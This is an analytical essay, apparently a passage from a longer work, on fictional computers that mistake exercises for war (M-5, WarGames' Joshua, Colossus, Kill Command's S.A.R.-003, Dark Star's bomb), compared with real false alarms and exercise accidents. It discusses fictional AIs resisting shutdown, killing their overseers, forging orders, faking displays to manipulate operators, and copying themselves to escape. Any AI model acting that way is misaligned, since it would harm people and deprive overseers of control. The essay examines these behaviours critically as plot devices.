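The decoy makes the danger believable because the M-5 already has the equipment for it. Starfleet gave the computer control of every circuit on the ship, including the circuits that show the crew which ones are live. The force field is much less convincing. The reader who asked about a scram switch also wondered how the M-5 could generate a force field, and suggested "extra parts" in its casing. The M-5 is a box that Daystrom has just installed, and nobody mentions fitting it with a shield or a beam weapon. But the plot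 needs them, because otherwise Kirk would unplug the computer halfway through the episode.

Daystrom is a more convincing obstacle than the force field. He knows the machine best, and he asks for time to correct it. "You don't shut a child off when it makes a mistake," he tells McCoy. Daystrom copied his own mind into the M-5, but engineers can feel this way about a project without having done that. By the time Kirk stops listening to him, the M-5 has its own power supply.

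The computer also controls the radio. During the first drill it answers Commodore Wesley's call before the communications officer can, which seems merely efficient. In the second it blocks all replies, so Wesley hears no explanation for the attack and blames Kirk, even though he had brought Kirk the orders to put the computer in charge. *Episode Review of Star Trek* finds it odd that Wesley keeps begging Kirk to stop and never works out that the computer has gone wrong.

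Wesley's mistake serves to make Kirk's position worse, but the danger hardly depends on it. A commodore who understood the situation would still have to stop the Enterprise, perhaps sooner, since he could not hope to scare the M-5 into stopping. He might at least have pulled his ships out of range instead of pleading. The cut communications matter more, because only Kirk knows both that the attack is a mistake and that his crew is innocent, and he can't tell anyone.

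### A shutdown that would launch the missiles

In *WarGames*, the officers can reach the computer, Joshua, but dare not turn it off. Once NORAD's bases have answered their telephones and the alert is over, Joshua locks everyone out of its system and begins trying codes on the missile silos. The *WarGames* summary on the French website Scifi-Movies gives the officers six minutes. General Beringer wants to unplug the computer, but McKittrick tells him that the silos would treat a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD, and that their computers would carry out their last instructions and launch.

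Engineers call such an arrangement "fail-deadly", as opposed to "fail-safe". If an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying one headquarters, it would have a strong reason to destroy it first, so the silos have to treat silence from NORAD as an attack. But unplugging the headquarters produces the same silence as bombing it, so the silos can't distinguish the two, just as a computer can't distinguish an unmarked exercise from a real battle.

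Purdue cyberTAP says the computer carries out its plan on the assumption that NORAD has been destroyed. This may be a garbled version of McKittrick's warning, in which the silos, not the computer, would operate on that assumption, and only if somebody pulled the plug.

The idea appeared earlier, as comedy, in *Dr. Strangelove*, which opens with rumours of a secret Soviet "doomsday device". The Soviet ambassador later explains that it will go off by itself after an attack, or if anyone tries to disarm it. Dr Strangelove approves, because a threat that somebody can cancel deters less, but he points out that the device is useless if its owners keep it secret. The Soviet Union later built a related system called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s and could pass on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, it checked for signs of nuclear explosions and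 for lost contact with the leadership, and left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

Without those extra checks, silence alone would trigger a launch in McKittrick's version, so a power cut or maintenance at NORAD would start the war. His version also makes the launch codes hard to explain. Joshua needs them to launch, yet the silos would apparently launch without them if Joshua stopped transmitting, so it could have launched the missiles by going silent. The silos may hold a sealed order for that one case, and Joshua may not know about it, but the film does not say so.

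Viewers have argued about whether the setup makes sense. One TV Tropes contributor sees no sensible use for a system in which a game leads to a launch. Other viewers had suggested that the staff didn't know to separate the game from the weapons, but this contributor suspects that the programmer connected them on purpose. Another contributor replies that the film explains everything, starting with the missile-crew test. The test explains why the military wanted an automatic launch, but not why it left a game on the same machine.

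Despite its holes, the warning about the silos is still the best explanation in any of these works for why the operators can't just pull the plug. The network's designers made it impossible to shut down safely, for a reason that seemed good to them, and nobody considered that they would one day need to. The audience therefore doesn't have to imagine that the computer grew a shield.

### Forged orders and false displays

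The marines in *Kill Command* lose contact with the outside world when they land. Horror films isolate their characters so often that this needs little explanation, but the exercise makes it easier to accept here because nobody at headquarters would expect much news from a remote island during a two-day exercise.

The order that sent the marines there is more original. S.A.R.-003 wrote it, and they obeyed because it arrived in the usual way. Sending a message in the name of the marines' superiors is far more useful to S.A.R.-003 than blocking its operators' messages, as the M-5 does. Humans still act on a forged order, but they carry out the machine's decision, believing it to be their commander's. The forgery is also quite plausible, since any computer that distributes orders has most of what it needs to issue one.

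False displays work in a similar way. An operator who believes the screen has no reason to switch the machine off, and may well do what it could not do alone. When the WOPR puts imaginary missiles on NORAD's screens, it has no launch codes, but the officers do. COVE's *John Badham, Dir., War Games (1983)*, an entry in an online teaching collection, describes the computer as trying to manipulate NORAD into a first strike. The officers would have called it retaliation, but it would have been a first strike because no Soviet missile was in the air.

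In the opening of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), an artificial intelligence called the Entity fakes an attack on the Russian submarine Sevastopol. The Sevastopol is under the Arctic ice when its sonar picks up a hostile submarine, which appears to fire on it. The captain fires back. The enemy submarine and its torpedo then vanish from the displays, because neither existed, and the captain's torpedo turns round and sinks the Sevastopol, killing everyone aboard.

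Like the officers at NORAD, the crew of the Sevastopol react to an invented enemy with real weapons, though no exercise is under way and the Entity is not confused. Beringer's staff can phone an air base to check, but a submerged submarine has almost no way to ask anyone whether a sonar contact is real. A source of information independent of the machine is enough to expose a false display, so the plot device is most believable where nobody has one. The returning torpedo is harder to believe. A false contact could trick the captain into firing, but the Entity would also have to control the torpedo to steer it back, and it seems to have whatever control a scene requires.

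### How Kirk argues the M-5 to death

With the crew unable to disconnect the M-5, and Wesley authorised to destroy the ship, Kirk talks to it. In the summary on TV Tropes, Spock advises him to treat it as a person rather than a computer. The argument he builds runs roughly like this:

1. The M-5 must survive so that it can protect people.
2. Murder breaks the laws of man and God, so the M-5 cannot murder.
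3. Nobody is alive aboard the Excalibur, which the M-5 attacked.
4. The M-5 has therefore committed murder.
5. The penalty for murder is death.
6. The M-5 must therefore die.

Kirk stops the M-5 mostly by asking it questions. He asks why it must survive, why it cannot murder and what the penalty for murder is, and it answers. It then says "This unit must die," shuts down and lowers the ship's shields.

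Daystrom had already told the M-5 that it was killing people, and according to Sixties City it dismissed him by saying it was only defending itself. It could do so because "This unit cannot murder" is ambiguous. Kirk would take it to mean that the M-5 must not murder, but the M-5 apparently also takes it to mean that it never does. On that reading, anyone who accuses it of murder must be mistaken, so testimony cannot persuade it otherwise.

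That is why Kirk has it scan the wreck. The M-5 trusts its own sensors, which find no life on a ship it knows it attacked. Presumably it hadn't checked for life before. A computer in a battle needs to know whether a target can still shoot, and it could track that without checking whether the people on board were alive.

The scan shows only that the crew are dead and that the M-5 killed them. Kirk goes further and calls this murder, and the M-5 does not argue. It could have repeated the defence it gave Daystrom a few minutes earlier, that it was under attack. A person who kills in the honest but mistaken belief that he is under attack may be guilty of something, but usually not of murder.

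The M-5 could also have accepted the charge of murder and gone on fighting. Its survival is supposed to protect people, and if it expects to save millions, a few hundred deaths would not outweigh that. Kirk's argument works because the M-5 treats the ban on murder as absolute. A machine that minimised expected harm, and gave enough weight to the possibility of a real attack, would have kept firing.

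The death sentence also depends on what Daystrom put into the machine. TrekToday's reviewer, Michelle Erica Green, notes that the Federation no longer punishes murder with death, and attributes the M-5's view to Daystrom's old-fashioned values. According to sivegame.netlify.app, an earlier episode names only one offence that still carries the death penalty, and it is not murder. Under the law of its own time, the M-5 might have sentenced itself to a rehabilitation centre like the one where Daystrom ends up.

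Kirk's argument therefore works only if the M-5 already accepts that human lives matter, that the law applies to it, that no purpose excuses murder, and that it should carry out its own sentence. TrekCore's summary attributes the M-5's remorse to Daystrom's conscience, so Kirk's method would be of little use against a machine without a conscience.

The later video game *Star Trek: Starfleet Academy* makes the same point. According to Memory Alpha, the Klingons, a warrior people, build their own M-5 from stolen plans. The player can defeat it by argument too, but instead of appealing to it about murder, the player points out that its success would deny Klingon warriors the chance to die gloriously in battle. Because the computer has Klingon values, it concludes that it must not exist.

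sivegame.netlify.app counts the M-5 as the fourth computer Kirk talks to death, and *Episode Review of Star Trek* finds the scene particularly close to his defeat of Nomad, a space probe, in "The Changeling". *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015) explains that Nomad seeks out new life and sterilises it because the programming of two probes became mixed. Nomad destroys whatever is imperfect. When Kirk tells it that it has mistaken him for its creator, it is imperfect by its own standard and destroys itself. That argument is tighter than the one he uses on the M-5, because a rule without exceptions obviously covers the machine that follows it, whether or not the machine feels guilt.

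Atkinson asks why nobody thought of talking to the M-5 before it attacked the fleet. Harper was already dead, so Kirk could have argued then that the machine had killed someone. But Daystrom had called that death an accident, and the M-5 could have done the same. It would be harder for it to dismiss a starship's whole crew as people who got in the way. That might explain the delay, but the likelier reason is that the episode needed a battle.

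The argument also leaves the Enterprise drifting without shields in front of ships that have orders to destroy it. Kirk could have Scott raise the shields, but he leaves them down and hopes that Wesley will understand. Spock remarks afterwards that this was the trap the M-5 should have set. Wesley, aboard the Lexington, can't tell a surrender from an ambush, which puts him in much the same position as the M-5 before the battle. He has already lost one crew, but he waits anyway, and Kirk later says he gambled on Wesley's humanity. The script presents this as proof that compassion separates people from machines, but Wesley also takes a considerable risk with the crews he has left.

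### Why tic-tac-toe ends in a draw

The WOPR has shown no sign of a conscience, and its lockout keeps officers from giving it orders. But it was built to play games and still accepts requests for one, so David and Falken ask it to play. David plays tic-tac-toe against it without result, then has it play itself by setting the number of players to zero. In the oral history *WarGames* (2008), the screenwriter Lawrence Lasker traces this idea to David Scott Lewis, the hacker he used to phone at night with technical questions. Lasker asked whether a computer could play games with itself, and Lewis said, "Yes! Number of players: zero."

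Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, if each order of moves counts as a different game and play stops once someone has three in a row. Most of them have a winner.

| Result | Possible games | Share of all games | Chance if both sides move at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 131,184 | 51% | 58% |
| Second player wins | 77,904 | 31% | 29% |
| Draw | 46,080 | 18% | 13% |

The last two columns differ because any one short game is more likely to come up by chance than any one long game. The quickest wins take five moves. There are 8 lines to complete, 6 orders in which to fill each one, and 30 ways for the loser to place two marks elsewhere, so 8 × 6 × 30 = 1,440 games end this way.

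Good players still always draw. The second player cannot force a win. Suppose he had a method that always worked. The first player could then put a mark anywhere and follow the method himself, as though he had gone second. If it told him to take a square he already held, he could play anywhere else, because an extra mark never hurts in this game. Both players would then be sure to win, which is impossible.

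The first player cannot force a win at tic-tac-toe. His best hope is to threaten two lines at once, since his opponent can block only one. If the first player starts in the centre, the second should take a corner. If he starts anywhere else, the second should take the centre. With careful play after that, the second player can always prevent a double threat. A computer can check this by working backwards. It marks every finished board as a win, a loss or a draw, then gives each earlier board the best result that the player whose turn it is can force. Only 5,478 different positions can occur, and the empty board is a draw.

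The screens fill with draws when Joshua plays itself, so it evidently plays well from the start or learns very fast. A beginner's games against itself would mostly have winners, about seven in eight if it moved at random. GamesRadar+'s *Perfectly summates the self destructive nature of war*, an article in praise of the scene, explains that the WOPR doesn't fully understand stalemate. It has always improved its score by practicing more, which doesn't work in this game.

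### From a drawn game to a nuclear war

Joshua finds the last of the launch codes, then runs quickly through its list of simulated nuclear wars. Each one ends with "WINNER: NONE". It calls nuclear war a strange game in which "the only winning move is not to play", gives up control of the missiles and offers Falken a game of chess.

Joshua gets the launch codes even though, according to Scifi-Movies, the computer is using all its system resources on tic-tac-toe. So David does not prevent a launch merely by keeping it busy. Once Joshua has the codes, nothing technical prevents it from launching the missiles, so the ending has to depend on what it concludes.

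Tic-tac-toe is a poor basis for the computer's conclusion about nuclear war. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, a perfectly played game scores the same as not playing, so a program that only maximizes its score has no reason to stop. Jennifer stopped playing because she was bored, which the score doesn't measure. In a nuclear war, both sides lose. "WINNER: NONE" describes both that outcome and a drawn game, and the ending works only if the audience overlooks the difference.

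The trouble gets worse when one asks how Joshua scores a war. It offered David projected kill ratios, which compare one side's losses with the other's. By that measure, a war that killed 60 million Russians and 40 million Americans would be an American victory, and some of Joshua's scenarios would surely end that way. If it instead counts its own side's dead, any nuclear war scores worse than peace, and Joshua should have noticed this before David called, because it had already fought the Third World War many times.

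The film's best defence is that nobody had ever offered Joshua peace as a move. Joshua's job was to improve the score within a war that had already begun, just as a chess program looks for good moves without considering whether to play. Tic-tac-toe introduces the idea that a whole game may not be worth playing, which Falken says he could never teach it, and Joshua tests that idea on its simulated wars. On this reading the step is reasonable, but Joshua still has to apply a lesson from a nine-square game to a world war without anyone telling it to, and this is probably the hardest thing to believe about it.

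The answer also depends on the figures in the program. Planners who thought a nuclear war could be won would have built a simulation that occasionally produced a winner, and playing tic-tac-toe would not have changed its results. David and Falken don't know what Joshua will find, and if one scenario had ended in victory, Joshua would have had the launch codes to carry it out.

### The bomb that doubts its senses

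John Carpenter's comedy *Dark Star* (1974) came out between the two stories, and its last scenes make a useful comparison with both. The crew of a spaceship destroy unstable planets with intelligent, talking bombs. A fault has already sent Bomb 20 out by mistake, and the ship's computer has had to persuade it to return. When the crew give it a genuine order to drop and explode, it stays attached to the ship with its countdown running and sees no reason to disobey the order.

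Lieutenant Doolittle consults the ship's dead commander, whom the crew keep frozen and can still talk to. The commander suggests teaching the bomb phenomenology, a branch of philosophy that studies experience as it appears to the person having it. Doolittle floats out in a spacesuit and asks the bomb how it knows that it exists. It answers that it thinks, therefore it is. He asks how it knows that anything else exists, and it says that its senses tell it so but admits that it cannot prove them right. This means it cannot be sure that it ever received an order to explode, and it goes back into its bay to think.

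This is quite a good argument, because the bomb has received false orders before and its sensors are the only evidence for this one. The flaw appears when another crewman, Pinback, tells it to disarm. His order comes through the same sensors, so the bomb calls him "false data" and ignores him. Having decided that nothing exists except itself, it reflects on its purpose, says "Let there be light" and explodes.

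Doolittle removes every reason for the bomb to believe the order but leaves its wish to explode. Under Bayes' rule, evidence the bomb doesn't trust can't change its beliefs in either direction, so it falls back on what it wanted before anyone spoke to it. Teaching a machine to distrust its instruments also removes the hero's only way of telling it to stop. Kirk is luckier because the M-5 cares about something more than winning, and he uses its sensors to confront it with what it has done.

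Carpenter and his co-writer, Dan O'Bannon, may or may not have had Captain Kirk in mind, but the scene shows how convenient the earlier endings are. In those endings, once the hero finds a contradiction, the machine always draws the conclusion he hoped for. Bomb 20 follows the reasoning but reaches a different one.

### Endings by force

Force ought to be more reliable than persuasion, because it would work equally well on an honestly mistaken computer and an indifferent one. In the two famous cases, the writers had to rule it out to give Kirk and David a reason to talk to the machine. Wesley could destroy the M-5 only by killing everyone aboard the Enterprise, and cutting off the WOPR would launch the missiles.

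In most of the later stories about training machines, people can still stop the machines by force. In *Small Soldiers*, Alan sets off an electromagnetic pulse at the power lines, which burns out the Commandos' chips. The Gorgonites have the same chips and survive only because they happen to be sheltering under a fallen satellite dish. The method is sensible because it destroys a part that every one of the machines needs and doesn't depend on persuading them. Commander Shepard's method on the Moon in *Mass Effect* is even cruder. Shepard shoots the program's hardware, bunker by bunker, and learns only afterwards that the program may have been a mind that could be talked to.

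In *Stealth* and *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, the humans first use force against the machine, but the fighting ends peacefully. Gannon proposes a truce to the drone EDI after both aircraft are damaged, when each of them has something to gain by it. He bargains with the machine rather than refuting it, and this requires less of the machine than any other peaceful ending, because it only has to prefer surviving to fighting on. Spartacus, in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, stops because it has come to recognise the humans as minds like its own. That ending is more hopeful than Kirk's but less secure, since many people have kept fighting enemies they recognised as fellow minds.

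In the film of *Colossus*, every attempt to stop the computer by force fails. The programmers try to overload it, and it has them executed. The military tries to disarm the warheads under cover of routine maintenance, and Colossus detonates two of them in their silos. The computer's designers had sealed it inside a mountain so that no enemy could sabotage it, and they cannot get in either. This lockout is the least contrived in the group, because Colossus uses only defences that its owners ordered.

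*Kill Command* gives another reason to doubt that force can stop the machine. The surviving marines win their last fight, which would have been enough against Evolver or a computer in an engine room. But S.A.R.-003 is a program, and it has copied itself into Katherine Mills, who leaves the island with the marines.

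## Real exercises that were taken for attacks

On 9 November 1979, three and a half years before *WarGames* opened, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack by Soviet missiles. The missiles were part of a simulation that NORAD was using to test its computers. The incident is the closest real case to the false missiles in the film, though no computer was playing a game and nobody lost control of a weapon.

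### The test attack at NORAD

In the late 1970s NORAD was replacing the computers that turned satellite and radar signals into warnings, and it tested the new software on the machines that were watching for missiles. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, data from a test scenario accidentally got into the live computers. Newspapers soon blamed a staff member for loading a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers, calls this a distortion, because NORAD was running the simulated attack on purpose and it passed into the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the fault.

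The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. After six minutes the satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, and the commanders decided not to retaliate.

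They could check because the simulation had entered the system after the sensors. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that the satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor while the radars track the missile itself, so each can confirm or contradict the other. This check would not have worked if the test had also fed false signals into the satellites and radars.

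The most famous part of the story is also the least certain. Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, wrote that an aide, William Odom, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. In a second call, Odom reported 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Brzezinski had not woken his wife because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. But a later posting by the National Security Archive gives the number of missiles on the screens that day as 1,400, and it quotes Odom describing a conference call he listened to during another false alarm, in June 1980. Brzezinski may have confused the two false alarms.

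The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, thought the reply gratuitously insulting and was disturbed by how complacent officials had become about false alerts.

NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test centre with a working equivalent of the warning computers, so that nobody would need to test software on the live system. NORAD had already moved its simulations to another building when cinema audiences saw the WOPR playing games on the computer that could launch the missiles.

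### Test messages full of zeros

The false alarm of June 1980 did not involve an exercise, but it shows how closely a test can resemble a real warning. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a faulty 46-cent chip began changing some of the zeros to twos.

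Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles and, eighteen seconds later, showed more. Its bomber crews started their engines. When its staff telephoned NORAD, the staff there saw no sign of an attack, because they had no display of what their own computers were sending out. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error recurred, and the bomber crews ran to their aircraft again.

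NORAD afterwards changed the format of its test messages, which marked them as tests more clearly than a row of zeros had. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had judged the false data correctly and only people could order a response. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the same error might have had worse results during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the time.

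In March 1980 a Soviet submarine force fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of its training, and one seemed to be heading towards the United States. American commanders convened a conference to assess the threat. The missiles were real and the sensors worked, so checking satellite data against radar would only have confirmed that something was flying, and the officers still had to work out where it was going.

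### The night drill on the USS Saratoga

In the autumn of 1992 the American aircraft carrier Saratoga was in the Aegean for a NATO exercise. Admirals had divided the ships into two sides, with orders to find and "destroy" each other in simulated attacks. The Turkish destroyer Muavenet was on the opposing side, about three miles from the carrier.

On the evening of 1 October, the officer in charge of the Saratoga's combat centre planned a short-notice drill in which the crew would pretend to fire Sea Sparrow missiles at three of the opposing ships. An account by the US Navy's Naval Safety Command, based on the official inquiry, describes the drill almost minute by minute.

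Shortly after 23:30, a supervisor woke two sailors who slept in the missile control room because the ship was short of beds. One thought at first that it was an exercise, but they had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night, and the officer who telephoned them sounded urgent. A third sailor took over a console in the combat centre, where he would pass orders to the other two. People helped him look for a headset because his was missing, but nobody told him about the drill.

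At 23:54 he told the missile crew to "arm and tune". To him and the crew, this meant preparing live missiles for launch. The officers had approved the step without knowing what the words meant. A crew member asked, "Is this the real thing?" and the console operator replied, "Yes, this is real world." He didn't check with the officers, who were in the same room. As the crew switched the missiles to "arm", they could hear jets preparing to take off from the deck above.

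Two missiles left the ship just after 00:04. When the officers heard, they responded, "What do you mean, birds away?!" The missiles hit the Muavenet's bridge seventeen seconds after launch, killing five people, including the captain, and seriously injuring thirteen.

The officers and the missile crew each had a consistent but different understanding of what was happening, and nothing anyone said revealed the difference. The officers never used the word "exercise" in their orders to the console operator. An order without that word is normally treated as real, so he had some excuse for thinking the attack was real. But the ship had been in a large exercise for a week, so an unexplained order to attack three nearby ships should have looked like part of it.

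The sailor who pressed the button had less chance of noticing. The only person he could talk to in the combat centre was the console operator, and he could not tell for himself whether a target was friendly. He was in much the same position as a computer in a bunker that gets all its information through one cable. The inquiry called him a "trigger" directed by others.

The carrier also had a good crew. Its operations department had won an award as the best on the east coast, and an inspector had ranked its combat centre first among the carriers he had seen. As with the M-5, success in earlier tests was a poor guide, because the tests had apparently not covered this kind of situation.

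The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Halts Missile Use in Wake of Turkish Deaths* reported that the US Navy had suspended use of the Sea Sparrow on dozens of ships. The inquiry found a chain of mistakes, though some people in Turkey wondered whether the Americans had fired deliberately. About 300 of the Muavenet's sailors sued the United States, and both sides agreed that no equipment had failed and that no Navy rule had required anyone to keep repeating "THIS IS A DRILL".

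The sailors lost in *Aketepe v. United States*, where Judge Schlesinger (1996) held that a court could not decide how much a crew must be told for a drill to be safe and still resemble battle. The appeal court agreed. In *Aktepe v. United States*, Judge Black (1997) wrote that the trade-off between safety and combat effectiveness was for the armed forces to make. The officials in *WarGames* make that trade-off when they test their missile crews, but it doesn't describe the Saratoga very well. According to the Navy's own inquiry, the officers there simply failed to brief the missile crew. Nobody had decided to keep the crew uninformed for the sake of realism.

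Five years earlier, during a 1987 exercise, a fighter from the same carrier, the Saratoga, had shot down a US Air Force reconnaissance jet that was playing an attacker. According to The War Zone, the Navy pilot was sent to intercept the jet and followed it for about fifteen minutes, unsure whether it was the intruder he had been warned about. He then fired a real missile. The two men aboard the jet ejected and survived. Naval Safety Command blames assumptions and informal communication for that accident too.

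### The Hawaii alert

On 13 January 2018, an unscheduled drill set off a false alarm in Hawaii. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency ran the drill at a change of shift and played a recorded warning to the staff. Federal investigators found that the recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "This is not a drill."

One officer said he heard only the second part. He sent a real alert to phones across the state, warning people that a ballistic missile was on its way and that they should take shelter. The agency had no cancellation message ready and took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. The harm was mostly fear, because the officer's software could warn the public but could not fire weapons.

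### The gun at Lohatla

The accident at the Lohatla training centre sounds the most like science fiction, but it probably has the least to do with the genre. On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun there turned towards its own side and fired, killing nine South African soldiers and injuring fifteen others. The first newspaper story, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), described a "computerised" gun that swung wildly, sprayed hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines while an officer tried to stop it. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) repeated an early theory about a software glitch, and its headline treated the gun as a berserk robot.

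The defence minister gave a less dramatic account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). Lekota said that eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, for a live-fire exercise against targets on the ground. The guns could work electrically, with computerised limits on where they pointed, but that day the crews had set them to manual and clamped the barrels in position. The gun at the right-hand end jammed. Technicians repaired it, and when it fired again it swung left, along the row. One barrel fired 15 to 20 shells.

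The published timings are inconsistent. Lekota said the burst lasted less than a second, and the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives an eighth of a second. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reports eight shells in two seconds. A gun of this type usually fires about nine shells a second from each barrel, so 15 to 20 shells would take about two seconds and eight would take just under one. In an eighth of a second it would fire about one. Whichever figure is right, the burst was far too short for anybody to reach an off switch.

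A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the board found a broken link between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

The board and the police ruled out both software and negligence. Richard Young, a defence technology expert whom Engelbrecht quotes, disagreed about negligence. He said the gun seemed to lack its end-stops, which should have cut its power and kept it from turning beyond a set arc. Both explanations could be right, since a broken pin could explain why the gun turned and missing end-stops could explain why it turned so far. Neither requires the gun to have identified the soldiers as enemy targets, and the same faults would have been just as dangerous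 in a war.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO staff practised the release of nuclear weapons in a command post exercise called Able Archer 83. Everyone taking part knew the war was imaginary. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders, who were watching from outside, thought the exercise might be cover for a real attack.

Soviet leaders did worry about a surprise attack in general. The National Security Archive (2018) published a 1981 speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it the agency's main objective to detect preparations for one. By the time of the Able Archer 83 exercise, he led the Soviet Union. The archive concludes from this and other papers that senior figures in the intelligence services, the military and the Politburo feared a Western first strike in 1983, "to varying degrees". An earlier posting by the National Security Archive (2013) identifies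 at least four features of Able Archer 83 that earlier exercises had lacked, so people who knew the routine might have had some reason to look more closely.

The Soviet forces also reacted. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Europe at the time, later described an alert in which Soviet aircraft stopped flying for days. In excerpts published in Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, he adds that photographs taken on 9 November showed fully armed fighters on alert at an East German base. Perroots advised against raising the American alert level in response, and the exercise ended on schedule. A presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990. Its secret report, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), found that the United States might have put relations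 with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" without meaning to.

An American intelligence estimate of 1984 described the Soviet reaction to Able Archer as elaborate but judged that the leaders in Moscow saw no genuine danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the war scare is largely a myth. He pointed out that the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services knew Able Archer was a regular event and followed it as they had followed other exercises.

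The armed fighter aircraft in East Germany don't prove that anyone expected an attack, since a commander who thought one very unlikely might still arm some aircraft as an easy precaution. There is strong evidence of a general fear of a first strike and fairly good evidence of precautions during the exercise, but much less evidence that anyone at the top believed an attack was about to begin.

The Warsaw Pact had itself used manoeuvres as cover for its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, so NATO could not have removed the doubt by labelling the exercise more clearly.

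### Which steps of the story took place

If people can stand in for the machine, some of these cases include the third step of the plot, in which somebody treats an exercise as combat, but they have very little else in common with the plot.

| Case | Where the confusion arose | Steps of the story present |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | In the data, then briefly in people | 3 in part |
| Able Archer, 1983 | In people outside the exercise, if at all | 3 at most |
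| Saratoga, 1992 | In people | 3, and 2 in part |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Nowhere | None |
| Hawaii, 2018 | In one person | 3 in part |

The confusion did not arise from a machine's judgement in any of the five cases. This is weak evidence that a machine would judge well, because no machine was given that task. NORAD's computers passed on the data they received, and people interpreted it.

The real cases lack the fourth step, the struggle for control. It takes up most of "The Ultimate Computer" and the last part of *WarGames*, but on the Saratoga and at Lohatla there was no time for it. The officers on the carrier learned of their mistake only after the missiles had been launched.

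The cases also complicate the advice to keep people in the loop. People stopped the alarm of 1979, but on the Saratoga several people passed the mistake along between the planning of the drill and the firing. NORAD's officers could check their computers against satellites and radars, while the missile crew had only the console operator, who shared their mistake.

Few of these events could have influenced the famous stories. Able Archer, for example, took place five months after *WarGames* opened. Newspapers reported the November 1979 alarm within days, just as Lasker and Parkes were starting work on the film, and General Hartinger told them about false alarms when they visited NORAD. The 1979 alarm is therefore a likely influence, though neither writer is on record as naming it as the source of the film's false missiles.

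The M-5 predates all of these incidents. In 1960 a radar in Greenland had picked up echoes from the moon and triggered a false warning of a missile attack, but nobody was holding an exercise. A closer match occurred on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Operators at a radar station in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported a real missile heading for Florida. *Star Trek*'s writers could hardly have known about it, since the public did not learn of the incident for many years.

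## What the stories did to law, news and public opinion

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The Reagan Library's list of the films he saw in office confirms the date. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, had arranged the showing. The Reagans had often come to his parents' dinner parties when he was a boy, and he told MEL Magazine that he rang Nancy Reagan's office after spotting her in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway.

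### The president's question

*‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016), which draws on interviews and documents from the Reagan Library, gives the best-known account of Reagan's response to *WarGames*. On the Wednesday after he saw the film, Reagan met his national security advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his index cards, described the plot in detail, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

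An older account, the Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991), puts the meeting two days after the film and mentions only some Democratic congressmen. It quotes Reagan as saying of the film's young hero, "He had tied into NORAD!" Vessey's absence from the account proves little, because the article is about Reagan's love of films and stops once it has shown him retelling one.

Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched *WarGames* with the Reagans, remembers Nancy Reagan asking first whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said it could and that he had done it himself, but he meant using the ring from a drink can to work a payphone. Weinberg told MEL Magazine that the film reinforced Reagan's wish to get rid of nuclear weapons, but he denies that films shaped Reagan's nuclear weapons policies.

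"Something like this" could mean a boy breaking into a military computer or a computer starting a war. The Pentagon answered the question about a break-in. Vessey passed it to Donald Latham, the official who dealt with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and that those countries could someday do the same to American ones. In Kaplan's account, nobody looks into whether a computer might try to launch missiles by itself.

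### What the directive covers

Fifteen months after the film, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). The directive warns that foreign powers are already exploiting electronic systems and that terrorists and criminals could too. It sets up a steering group of senior officials and makes the director of the NSA the "national manager" for the security of these systems.

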